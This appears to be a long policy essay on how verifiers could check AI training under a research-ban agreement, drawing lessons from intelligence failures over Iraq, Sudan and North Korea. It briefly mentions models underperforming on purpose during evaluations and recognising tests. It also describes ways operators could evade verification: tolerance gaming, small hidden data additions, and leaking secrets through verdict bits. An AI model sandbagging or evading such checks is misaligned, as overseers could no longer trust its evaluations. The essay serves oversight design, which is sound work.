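A verifier who retrained a whole model and compared only the end result would wrongly accuse nearly every honest operator. The verifier has to re-run short segments instead, with a tolerance above the errors of honest re-runs and below the distance between unrelated models. Suppose unrelated models are 100 units apart and honest re-runs of a segment differ from the recorded result by 1 to 5 units (invented figures). A tolerance of 10 would accept all the honest segments and reject one that differed by 40. A tolerance of 3 would reject some honest segments, and a tolerance of 60 would accept many false ones. The right value depends on the chip, the model, the data and the length of the segment, so someone has to measure it beforehand. Whatever the tolerance, an operator could still make changes too small to exceed it.

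### How many segments to check

If a share f of the segments is false, and re-running a false segment always exposes it, then n random checks find at least one false segment with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of segments that are false | Chance with 10 checks | Chance with 59 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 299 |
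| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The number of checks hardly depends on the length of the training, so the share of training that has to be repeated depends on how many segments the operator divides it into. With 1,000 segments, 59 checks repeat 5.9 per cent of the original training. The chemistry company's large job took about 43 hours on eight H100s, so checking it would take about two and a half hours on the same chips. With 10,000 segments, the share falls to 0.6 per cent, but the operator has to store ten times as many checkpoints. For a model with a billion parameters, 1,000 checkpoints take up about 4 terabytes, or roughly three times that if they include the running averages that many optimisers need to resume exactly.

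The verifier must choose which segments to re-run after the operator has handed over a hash of the whole transcript, because an operator that knew the choice could make sure those segments were genuine. Re-runs may also miss some false segments. If re-running a false segment exposes it only 80 per cent of the time, the chance of finding at least one with 59 checks falls from 95 to 91 per cent, and the verifier needs 74 checks to bring it back to 95 per cent.

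Jia and colleagues' verifier re-runs the segments in which the weights moved furthest, because steps in honest training are usually small and a forger is likely to leave a jump somewhere. If the operator saves ten checkpoints in each pass through the data, re-running the segment with the largest change in every pass takes a tenth of the computation of the original training. This catches careless forgeries sooner than random checks would, but the operator can predict which segments the verifier will choose, so a verifier could also re-run some at random.

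The verifier could re-run every segment of a small experiment, but there may be thousands of experiments, so it could sample whole jobs in the same way. Checking 59 of 10,000 jobs would probably expose an operator that had falsified 5 per cent of the 10,000, but if only one job were false, the check would have a 0.6 per cent chance of finding it.

### Forged transcripts

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a transcript would take at least as much computation as training the model. In 2022 and 2023, other researchers showed that forgeries could pass with less. Broadly, they exploited the check's tolerance and the trainer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the data. In 2022, all seven of the original researchers and a new colleague wrote a paper on the limits of proving the method secure.

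Jia and colleagues designed the method to settle disputes over stolen models and to check the work of hired computers, where a cheat is trying to avoid the cost of training. A state that hides forbidden training, by contrast, has already paid for it and might be willing to pay again for a convincing fake.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to deal with this richer opponent in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They wanted a trainer to be able to prove which data produced a model. One reason they mention is that some countries distrust one another's claims about military AI.

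One safeguard requires the trainer to calculate a number from the hashes of all the training data, and that number determines both the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one character of the data completely changes the order. This makes it hard for the trainer to choose a final model first and then arrange innocent data that would produce it.

Their other main safeguard relies on the fact that a model remembers best what it has just read. For a piece of data d and a checkpoint W, they measure

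memory = average loss on unseen data − loss on d

A model's memorization of a piece of training data is usually highest at the checkpoint saved just after it trained on that data. The verifier can therefore test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data that the transcript lists for the preceding segment. This requires only running the model, which takes much less computation than training it. Choi and colleagues estimate that testing a 1 per cent sample of the data takes 1.3 per cent of the computation used in the original training, not counting any segments that the verifier re-runs.

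The researchers tested this on a small version of GPT-2 with about 120 million parameters, which they trained for 18,000 steps, and on published checkpoints of other language models with up to a billion parameters. The memory effect was clearer in larger models. They also falsified their own transcripts by joining the records of two different runs or inventing intermediate checkpoints. In both cases, the expected pattern of memory was missing.

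Secretly adding data was harder to catch. The memory test couldn't detect it, because a verifier can't test a model's memory of data the verifier doesn't know about. But even when the extra data made up only 5 per cent of one segment, the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and re-running it confirmed that something was wrong. Choi and colleagues accept that a modest addition to a few segments could escape detection.

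That weakness would be serious for a verifier looking for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model can learn from a few examples. I think it matters less for a research ban, because a company would probably need a lot of general text to turn its chemistry model into a strong general-purpose one. A bigger gap is that the protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces the data during training, so nobody can fix their order in advance.

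The verifier also has to see the data, the weights and the code. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on a sealed cluster that both sides trust, so that the operator has to hand over only hashes beforehand. *PoTS* (2025) describes a way to check steps during training, with each check running three times faster than the step. A verifier could then find a hidden change before the model was finished.

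### Making re-runs match exactly

If a re-run gave exactly the same weights, the verifier could compare hashes and would not have to allow for small differences. Srivastava and colleagues achieved this on three types of Nvidia chip. The trainer calculates with extra digits and rounds the results, which removes most of the differences between chips. Occasionally two chips get values on either side of a rounding boundary, so the trainer records which way it rounded in the doubtful cases and the verifier rounds the same way. The method worked for training ResNet-50, which has 23 million parameters, and for fine-tuning (further training) the small version of GPT-2.

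In their scheme, an auditor repeats the entire training, so the check takes as much computing as the original. If the final hashes differ, the auditor and the trainer compare hashes from halfway through the training, then from halfway through the half where the first difference lies, and so on. With 100,000 checkpoints, 17 comparisons are enough to find where they first differ. A judge then re-runs only that part to see who is right. *Verde* (2025) applies a similar idea to several trainers who do the same job, and needs at least one of them to be honest. Rival governments might meet that condition better than most, since they are unlikely to collude, but one would have to let the other run its code.

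Badash and colleagues instead leave the operator's training as it is. Their software reproduces an Nvidia chip's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, down to the last digit, if the operator says which chip it used. It did so for large matrices on three chip designs, but matrix multiplication is only one part of a training run.

The most complete example comes from the company Gensyn. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how they trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters using software that gives identical results on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. They published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundred steps. Anyone can re-run a step on a home computer and see whether its hash matches the published one, and enough volunteers could together check the whole run.

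By the earlier arithmetic, checking 59 of the run's roughly 850 segments would take a verifier about 7 per cent of the computation used in training. The added burden on the operator is much larger, because the training took about five times as long as it would have with ordinary optimised software. Donaghy and colleagues say this slowdown is partly why they used a tenth of the data that a comparable model had, and why their model scores worse on benchmarks. From the speeds they report, the run took about 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than half the amount at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require approval. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than 600 times as much computation as this run.

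### Proving a calculation without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof could let an operator keep its data and weights secret during the check. The operator runs a calculation and produces the proof, a short piece of data that it could not feasibly have made if the calculation were wrong. The verifier checks the proof without repeating the calculation or seeing the secret inputs.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proving training as much harder than proving a finished model's answers, and says researchers are still building prototypes. The idea of a zero-knowledge proof of training dates from 2023, when it worked for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Kaizen, a system from 2024, could prove the training of VGG-11, an older image-recognition model, but proving each step took 22 minutes according to Srivastava and colleagues, or about 15 according to *zkLLMPoT*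 (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Even at 15 minutes a step, a run of 78,000 steps would take more than two years to prove.

Researchers have extended proofs to larger models by covering less of the training. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove each step of a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. They tested the method on models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each step of similar training takes about 17 seconds, so proving 10,000 steps would take about two days. A laptop can check the final proof in about a fifth of a second.

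This might suit the chemistry company, which is adapting a published model. The proof could show that the company trained the model on a file with a particular hash. But a verifier who never sees the file would need other evidence that it contains chemistry and not general web text.

The system from Liang and colleagues lets an operator prove a model's score on test data but, despite its name, not how the model was trained. The operator commits to a set of weights, and the auditor then chooses the test data. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The model's architecture has to be public, a requirement that Baker and colleagues criticize in earlier proofs because developers often treat their architectures as highly sensitive. Under a research ban, an operator might want to hide a new architecture.

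| Method | Largest model in the tests | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running segments (Jia and colleagues) | ResNet-50, 23 million parameters | The share of training that the verifier repeats |
| Memory tests (Choi and colleagues) | Published checkpoints, 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of the training, plus any re-runs |
| Recorded rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | Small GPT-2, about 120 million parameters | A full second training |
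| Reproducible software (Donaghy and colleagues) | Open-1B, 1.61 billion parameters | Training takes about five times as long |
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training (Kaizen) | VGG-11 | 15 to 22 minutes for each step |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (Liao and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters | Covers only a small set of added weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters | Does not cover the training |

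### What a perfect transcript would leave open

If somebody solved all these problems, a verifier could confirm every step of any training job exactly and with little computation. It could then establish which code and data produced a given model. It could show that the chemistry company had used general web text, or that an operator had used an optimiser missing from the approved list. That might be enough to decide whether a developer had broken an activity-based rule.

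The transcript would not show why anyone wanted the model. For example, if a university course repeated a frontier laboratory's published training job with exactly reproducible software, the two transcripts could be identical.

A transcript also leaves out what the operator learned from models it discarded, such as the six in agent-0412's scaling ladder. The transcript of a later, larger model would show that the company used the new optimiser, but not how it knew the optimiser was worth using. An agreement could require operators to keep transcripts of discarded runs too. The verifier could then confirm the six losses, but not which later decisions they influenced. Scher points out that researchers often write down their ideas and experiments because it helps their work, and a search warrant might uncover these records.

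Open-1B gives a real example. In an earlier run, the adjustments that the training code calculated grew steadily larger after about 25,000 steps, a sign of instability, so Donaghy and colleagues changed the recipe to stop it. Anyone who re-runs the published training can confirm that it includes the changes, but they would have to read the team's report to learn which failure led to them. A laboratory doing forbidden research would have no reason to publish such a report.

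## Do models and code say more than the activity that made them?

A verifier who cannot learn why a training job was run could judch what it produced. Research produces artefacts such as model weights, code, datasets and papers. If an agreement aims to stop anyone from building stronger general-purpose models, an unexpectedly strong model is more direct evidence of trouble than a list of the jobs that made it. Inspectors could review training code for new methods, test models for unexplained gains, or trace an artefact back through the log.

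### Reviewing training code for new methods

Scher suggests that operators submit the code for all training jobs on monitored chips, or only for the larger ones. Reviewers would check that each method in the code was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. They would need code that matches the hash in the log, the job's settings, and a record of the methods that existed before the agreement.

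To check whether the optimiser that agent-0412 tested on its scaling ladder is new, the reviewer finds the formula that updates the model's weights, ignores the names and comments around it, and looks for the same formula in the record. If there is no match, the method is new, and the reviewer must then decide whether it matters for frontier models. A method for removing hospital background noise from recordings probably doesn't, but an optimiser usually works on any neural network, so almost every new one would count as relevant, including one from the hospital supplier.

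The record of known methods will have gaps, because frontier laboratories keep many of their methods secret. An operator could therefore pass off a new method as an old secret. To prevent this, each laboratory could deposit a hash of its internal code when the agreement takes effect, and later reveal the old file to prove that it already had the method. (A whitelist avoids the problem by forbidding every unlisted technique, whatever its age.)

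Some advances hardly change the code. An engineer can adopt Chinchilla scaling, the rule for balancing model size and data, by changing two numbers in a settings file. Better training text can leave the training code unchanged. Scher expects improvements in data to be hard to detect and suggests cruder limits, such as on how much of the training text AI systems may write, which models may write it and which subjects it may cover.

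### A reviewer that returns only a verdict

Few operators would let foreign inspectors read their training code, so an AI system might read it instead and report only whether it breaks the rules. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar filter for the text that models read and write. One country builds the filter and the other runs it in its own data centre. The filter can send back only "permitted" or "not permitted".

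Even this can leak a little information, because 10,000 yes-or-no verdicts can carry up to 10,000 bits. That is about 1,250 letters of plain text, enough to describe a new optimiser. If only one verdict in a hundred can be a "no" without looking odd, the limit falls to about 100 letters. That is a small leak, but Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge.

The operator also wants to examine the reviewer for hidden ways of sending out secrets, while the verifier wants to conceal how it works, because an operator with a copy could practise evading it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries could jointly build an AI system to test one another's models, and a code reviewer could be built the same way. Joint construction would reassure both sides about leaks, but it would make evasion easier, since both would know the system well.

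A verdict without reasons also gives an accused government nothing to answer. If it is told only that its code contains a new training algorithm, it cannot point to the paper that published that algorithm years ago. Scher and Thiergart propose sending the cases flagged by their text filter to a multinational committee whose computers have no outside connection. Doing the same with code would mean that people read some of it, perhaps from 100 jobs out of 10,000. Other governments could test the reviewer with planted code, including some written to fool it.

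### A model that is ten times too good

Suppose inspectors test a model trained with 10^23 FLOP and find that it performs like earlier models trained with 10^24 FLOP, the most that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow. The model's operator has then matched those earlier models with a tenth of the computation.

Researchers have long used such comparisons to measure progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. A verifier can run the calculation the other way and ask how many years of progress a factor of ten represents:

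years = ln(10) / ln(g)

where g is the yearly gain in training efficiency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that put g at roughly 2 to 6. At a threefold gain, a factor of ten is about 2.1 years of progress, and at a sixfold gain it is about 1.3 years.

Not all of that progress need be illegal. If the earlier models date from a year before the agreement, the operator could have used everything that researchers discovered in that year. Only the remainder needs an explanation, and its size depends on g:

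| Yearly gain | Time to gain a factor of ten | Factor left unexplained after one legal year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | Never | 10 |
| 2 | 3.3 years | 5 |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 3.3 |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 1.7 |
| 50 | 7 months | None |

The extreme rows come from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose central estimate is 6 and whose range runs from 1 to 50. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. Their method assumes that

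score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. They then related capability to training computation F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, where each generation was built with one recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

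Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues also checked more directly by looking for later models that reached the same capability with less computation. This gave yearly gains from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but they consider this method less reliable.

The factor of ten is uncertain too, because inspectors observe test scores and must convert them into computation. With the average k, a factor of ten corresponds to a difference of 0.39 on the capability scale. The same difference would mean a factor of about 7 with the Llama 2 value of k and about 25 with the Llama 3.1 value. An unexplained factor of 1.7, as in the sixfold row, is therefore well within the measurement error.

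Past rates of progress may also be the wrong standard for a world with an agreement. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the measured progress came from larger training runs, because the best methods help more at larger scales. A cap on training would stop that growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts the part of their estimate that doesn't depend on scale into a yearly rate of about 9 per cent. At that rate a tenfold gain would take 26 years, so one soon after a cap took effect would be very suspicious. But the estimate leaves out gains from better data, because Gundlach and colleagues found the existing estimates of those gains too uncertain.

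Inspectors could avoid yearly rates by listing the known methods in the model's code and multiplying their published gains, but the product tends to overstate how much those methods explain. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from improvements they had tested separately, they got a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the improvements gained only a factor of 7.9. An inspector relying on the product would have wrongly concluded that known methods fully explained a tenfold gain.

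### Innocent reasons for a high score

The comparison may be unfair. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) warns that comparing models from different families makes such estimates less reliable, because the models differ in more than computation. It also notes that Google's PaLM-540B was trained too little for its size. A newer model could match a badly balanced one with less computation, without any new method. Ho and colleagues mention that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. Treating that gap as a month's progress would imply a yearly gain of more than 200 million-fold.

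Better data is another possible cause. Gundlach and colleagues found estimates of up to a threefold gain from choosing data well, and the small models that Patel and Han trained gained far more. Whether this cause is innocent depends on when somebody invented the data filter and whether the agreement restricts work on data.

A company may also have used distillation, training its model on a stronger model's outputs. Its model then benefits from the stronger model's training, which isn't counted in its own 10^23 FLOP. Ho and colleagues left known cases out of their main estimate, but developers often don't disclose distillation. Inspectors with a complete log can look for distillation by checking which model wrote the training data.

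Some models score higher because they do more computation when answering. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and none of that computation counts as training. Inspectors can limit the models they are comparing to the same amount of computation per question and see whether the gap in scores remains. Even if the gap disappears, the operator may have found a better way to train models to reason, so inspectors would also need to look at the training code.

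Finally, the test questions may have leaked into the training text. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text that included 0 to 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Scores hardly improved with up to ten copies, but jumped to near the maximum at around 100. The advantage disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so inspectors should write new questions.

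Far less leakage could mislead inspectors who measure loss instead of correct answers. With a single copy of the test in their training data, almost all the models had a lower loss on it than Schaeffer and colleagues estimated for any amount of training on clean text. A verifier who converted that loss into computation would conclude that the operator had made an infinite gain. The estimate extrapolates from models with at most 344 million parameters, but even a much smaller overestimate of the gain would be enough for a false accusation.

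### What a test result can support

Testing many models over time would not remove these problems. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their scale usually detected a sudden doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of the simulations without any acceleration. Even if it caught every real case, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6 and would raise a 1 per cent probability of acceleration to 2.6 per cent. A ban might make acceleration easier to detect, because capability should then stay nearly flat and any steady rise would stand out.

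A forbidden model may also score below its real ability. Scher and Thiergart note that developers can make a model underperform on purpose, that models may do so themselves, and that evaluators may not know how to bring out everything a model can do. Evaluators can reveal hidden abilities by training the model further, but this requires much more access than asking it questions.

Scher cites 2026 reports from Anthropic and Meta as evidence that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and says the field lacks tests that stay reliable when this happens. The agents in OpenAI's July incident also knew about their test, but they were trying to pass it, whereas a model trying to appear harmless would try to fail.

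Once inspectors have ruled out leaked questions and outside help, a high score shows that the model has the ability, because it can't fake correct answers to new problems. A low score is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing. Scher concludes that measured performance cannot be definitive and can "only indicate a need for further investigation". That seems right for the model that is ten times too good. The result would justify demanding the code and data behind the training job, but not accusing the operator of forbidden research.

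### Tracing an artefact to its jobs

An inspector first has to establish that the model being tested is the one in the log. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a sealed part of the chip that hashes the weights and code and signs the result. The inspector can compare this hash with the one from the end of training, and can re-run part of the training to confirm that the logged job produced those weights. When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, Nvidia's sealed mode for the H100 worked on only one chip at a time, and Nvidia had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks.

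A model's hash can change even if the model is nearly the same. Developers often adjust a model between outside testing and release, and rounding the weights to save memory changes every hash. Signed records of each change could show that the released model is a slightly altered copy of the tested one.

From there, the inspector follows the files backwards. In the invented log of ten jobs, the finished model was checkpoint K3. Job 7 read K2 and wrote K3, job 6 read K1 and wrote K2, and job 5 wrote K1. All three jobs read the text file T, which job 1 had cleaned. The inspector has therefore traced all of the model's training and the source of its data to four jobs.

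Tracing back through the files that the training jobs read misses the research in jobs 2, 3 and 4, which tested the new optimiser and forecast its effect, because no training job read a file that those jobs wrote. To find them, the inspector has to search forward from the optimiser code to every other job that used it, as in a graph of linked jobs.

A dataset is easier to trace than a paper. The log shows which jobs filtered the text and which model wrote any artificial examples, and inspectors can follow the data back to a public download or a purchase. For a paper, they can match the reported losses and model sizes to individual jobs, but the central idea may not trace back to any file. Tracing can also test an operator's records. Scher suggests comparing the records with publicly visible products. If the log is complete, a released model whose training job is not in the log must have come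 from somebody else.

### Is the result a better target than the research?

The main argument for judging artefacts is that they bear directly on the harm. The agreement is meant to prevent stronger models, and a test of a model's abilities is relevant whether its makers wanted a tutor for schoolchildren or a superintelligence. Inspectors don't have to settle whose purpose counts or interpret an agent's reasoning. Scher also considers model tests useful where governments allow little insight into how companies develop AI, since a test requires access to the model but not to the laboratory.

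Artefacts also last. An operator can explain away a scaling ladder as a temporary experiment, but a model in daily use can be tested later with better methods.

Models and code appear late in the work. Training a model with 10^23 FLOP on sixteen H100s would take about ten weeks. Inspectors could test checkpoints during training and stop the job before the model was finished if a score looked wrong, but the method that made the model so efficient would already exist.

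The draft bans some research to prevent discoveries that could let people train dangerous models on a few chips or in small scattered clusters. Deleting a suspicious model would not undo the discovery behind it, because anyone who understood the method could train another. The draft therefore also forbids states to publish or teach banned research.

Much of what researchers learn never becomes an artefact. A laboratory that tries thirty optimisers and discards twenty-nine has learned which ones to avoid, but inspectors may find no product from any of them. Researchers can also discover ideas by accident during permitted work. Scher and colleagues propose that each state set up a secure channel for researchers to report such discoveries and keep them from spreading. A researcher who used it would tell the verifier about an idea that no test of a finished model could yet have revealed.

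## How has evidence of weapons programmes been misread?

An inspector can trace an artefact to its source and still be wrong about what it was for. Intelligence agencies have made that mistake with genuine objects whose measurements nobody seriously disputed. Similarly, a verifier could trust the entries in an authentic log but would still have to infer the purpose of the work.

The best-documented case concerns aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy in 2001. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded in a joint estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and most of them regarded the tubes as "compelling evidence". The United States and its allies invaded five months later and found no such programme. The Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear* (2004), part of the final report by the team that searched the country, concludes that Iraq ended its nuclear programme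 in 1991 and most probably wanted the tubes for rockets. A presidential commission told President Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons, according to the Arms Control Association.

### One tube, two uses

The agencies obtained samples of the tubes when authorities abroad seized a shipment bound for Iraq. The tubes were made of 7075-T6, a strong aluminium alloy. Iraq's specifications gave an outer diameter of 81 millimetres and an inner diameter of 74.4 millimetres, so the walls were 3.3 millimetres thick.

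The CIA thought the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The Department of Energy, the government's main centre of nuclear expertise, thought they were bodies for the Nasser 81, a rocket that Iraq had copied from an Italian model called the Medusa. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) describes how the two sides read the same features:

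| Feature | Centrifuge reading | Rocket reading |
|---|---|---|
| 7075-T6 alloy | Such a strong alloy suggests a nuclear use | Fourteen other countries made rockets from it, and Iraq had declared in 1996 that it did too |
| Diameter and walls | Similar to two old centrifuge designs | Identical to the Nasser 81 |
| Tight tolerances | Too strict and too expensive for a rocket | Inexperienced engineers who copy a design often ask for more precision than they need |
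| Price of up to $17.50 each | A high price shows a high priority | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27, even without the tight tolerances |

The tubes were a poor fit for the old centrifuge designs. CIA analysts argued that the engineer Gernot Zippe's published description of one design allowed walls 1.0 to 2.8 millimetres thick. Even on that generous reading, the tubes' walls were half a millimetre too thick. The other design had thicker walls, but its inventor never got it to work beyond a pilot plant.

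The number of tubes was also odd. The Department of Energy estimated that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these inefficient centrifuges to make one bomb a year. Iraq was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and no country with a secret bomb programme had ever run close to that many.

### Tests of the wrong question

The CIA did test the tubes. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that the tubes could be used to enrich uranium, but a centrifuge Iraq had built before 1991 was four to five times as effective. A contractor then spun one of the tubes at 60,000 revolutions per minute to test its strength. Further tests in January 2003 seemed to show that the tubes were too weak, until the CIA objected to the method and the contractor sent corrected results for 90,000 revolutions per minute. The Department of Energy didn't accept the correction.

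All these tests checked whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge. Every agency agreed that they could, and many analysts took this as a sign that Iraq meant to use them that way. But a strong, precisely made tube may well suit both a rocket and a centrifuge. If half of all such rocket tubes could also work as rotors (an invented figure), learning that a tube could do so would only double the odds that it was meant for a centrifuge. The exact match with the Nasser 81 was much better evidence of the tubes' purpose. If one centrifuge order in 100 happened to match a rocket the buyer already made, the match would divide those odds by 100.

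A CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications to check whether the tubes were for rockets. The agency declined in early September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The mistake was to test only one hypothesis. A verifier would repeat it by asking only whether the hospital supplier's new optimiser could improve a frontier model, since almost any optimiser could. The verifier should also ask how well the optimiser fits the supplier's own explanation. If the log shows weeks of crashes in the speech-recognition model and the new code fixes exactly the step that failed, the optimiser fits that explanation as the aluminium tubes fitted the Nasser 81 rocket.

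### Why the centrifuge reading won

The CIA became more confident when the National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's specialists in conventional weapons, judged a rocket use "highly unlikely". The centre's judgement was independent of the CIA's, but its two main rocket analysts did not know the decisive fact, which was the dimensions of the Nasser 81. The Department of Energy had published them in August 2001, but the analysts said they never received that report.

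The agencies then held something like a vote on the disagreement. According to ISIS (2003), a Washington institute that studies nuclear proliferation, roughly ten agencies had one vote each, and the CIA won a majority. The Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The vote gave agencies without centrifuge experts as much influence as the Department of Energy, which had them.

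The Department of Energy nevertheless agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, for reasons other than the tubes. These included reports of a uranium deal with Niger, which turned out to be based on forged documents. One of the department's analysts later told the commission that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise. Only the State Department's bureau rejected both the tubes as evidence and the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

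All this rested on an assumption that Iraq must be hiding something. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee called it a "collective presumption". The committee found that officials read ambiguous evidence as proof and ignored or played down contrary evidence. It also found that the CIA's first reports on the tube tests were misleading and in places incorrect.

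When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the Army's analysts called this "a poorly disguised cover story" and counted it as evidence of guilt. Iraq would have said the same thing whether it was innocent or guilty, so the statement had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and the analysts could reasonably have ignored it. The WMD Commission concluded that in some quarters the centrifuge theory had become impossible to disprove.

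The analysts had reason to distrust Iraq. According to a defence of the CIA quoted by National Review, the Iraqi buyer tried to get the tubes back by claiming they were for racing cars in Lebanon. But UN sanctions prohibited Iraq from buying them for any purpose, so a rocket engineer had as much reason to lie as a nuclear one. Similarly, an AI company that disguises a training job may be breaking the agreement or hiding a product from a competitor.

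Even the true explanation, that the tubes were for rockets, left some of Iraq's behaviour hard to explain. The Iraq Survey Group found that a committee had tightened the rocket's specifications in 2000 to make it more accurate, reducing the permitted variation in a tube's mass from 150 grams to 30. Some of those changes made little technical sense. Engineers told investigators that committee members wanted to look effective and feared the head of the weapons industry. In late 2002 Iraq made rockets from its own, less precise tubes. These rockets passed their flight tests, yet Iraq kept trying to buy the precise tubes abroad.

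An analyst who assumed that Iraqi engineers asked only for what they needed would have looked for another purpose behind their requests. AI logs will contain plenty of unnecessary work too. An agent told to be thorough may train a model at six sizes when two would do, and a verifier who assumes that every job had a good reason will mistake those runs for a scaling ladder.

### Trailers and a single source

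After the invasion, soldiers found two trailers carrying tanks and pipes. In May 2003 the CIA said they were probably mobile plants for making biological weapons. The search team later concluded that the trailers were "almost certainly" built only to produce hydrogen, which Iraq's artillery used to fill weather balloons.

American agencies expected to find such trailers because of reports from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed on what he said, but would not give the Americans regular access to him. He was the source of almost 100 reports. The 2002 estimate cited several sources for the mobile plants, but the other three had supplied only one report each. American officials had already identified one of the three as a fabricator, and another withdrew his story in 2003. To find out what the trailers were, investigators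 showed photographs of them to Curveball, who recognised some parts. He was confirming his own story, and the CIA later withdrew his reports as fabricated.

The main mistake was treating repetition as confirmation. If one agent guesses in a hand-over note that its project is for a frontier model, and forty other agents copy the note into their plans, the log will contain forty-one statements of purpose that all come from one guess. A verifier can notice this more easily than the CIA could, because the log shows which agent read which file.

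The analysts also treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the trailers took, and analysts suggested that Iraq had put it up temporarily to deceive them. The CIA told a senior policymaker that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors showed that the mobile plants were well hidden. A verifier would make the same mistake if it found no larger job using agent-0412's optimiser and concluded that the company must be hiding one. If the log is complete, the absence of such a job is modest evidence that nobody has used the optimiser at scale.

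### A ship and a tunnel

In 1993 the United States accused China of shipping two ingredients for poison gas to Iran on a container ship, the Yin He. At American urging, countries in the region refused to let it dock, and it spent 24 days in international waters. China eventually agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia. The Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* (1993) reports that the State Department admitted a search of all 600 containers had found no sign of the chemicals. John Tkacik, then a China specialist at the department, recalls in ADST's *Spy vs. Spy* (2018) that the intelligence was supposedly "solid gold" and that the suspect container held toys and ballpoint pens.

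This error was about what the ship was carrying, not what the cargo was for. It came from treating intelligence as certain before anyone had checked it, and some officials would not give it up afterwards. They suggested that China had unloaded the chemicals earlier or thrown them into the sea, according to the South China Morning Post's *Yinhe incident shows US bad light*. A signed log would be most useful in a dispute of this kind. If an informant claimed that a company had trained a model on a certain date, the verifier could look for the training job, and its absence from a complete log would show that the claim was false.

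The inspection at Kumchang-ri in North Korea was less conclusive. In 1998 American analysts suspected that a large underground complex there would hold a secret reactor or a plant for separating plutonium, in breach of a 1994 agreement. In May 1999 North Korea let an American team inspect the site. The team found unfinished, mostly empty tunnels, and the State Department concluded that they were unsuitable for a reactor of the kind North Korea had built elsewhere. The department added that the site could house a nuclear facility if it were substantially changed.

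The analysts had inferred the purpose of a large space from what it might have been used for. An operator might similarly connect several thousand chips and prepare a huge collection of general text, then run nothing for months. The verifier could record the capacity and look again later, as the Americans did at Kumchang-ri in 2000, when they found no change. But that finding covered only one site, and North Korea was also acquiring centrifuge technology from Pakistan at about that time.

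### The Al-Shifa factory

In August 1998 American missiles destroyed Al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa. The main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent had secretly collected near the factory. American officials said the sample contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. They also alleged that the factory had financial links to Osama bin Laden.

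Critics objected that the case depended on one sample with no public record of who had handled it. Chemists disagreed about whether EMPTA also had commercial uses. The factory made medicines, although some officials had first suggested that it didn't. A chemist hired by the owner found no trace of EMPTA, but his samples were collected after the strike. Members of the Clinton administration still defended the decision years later, and the dispute remains open.

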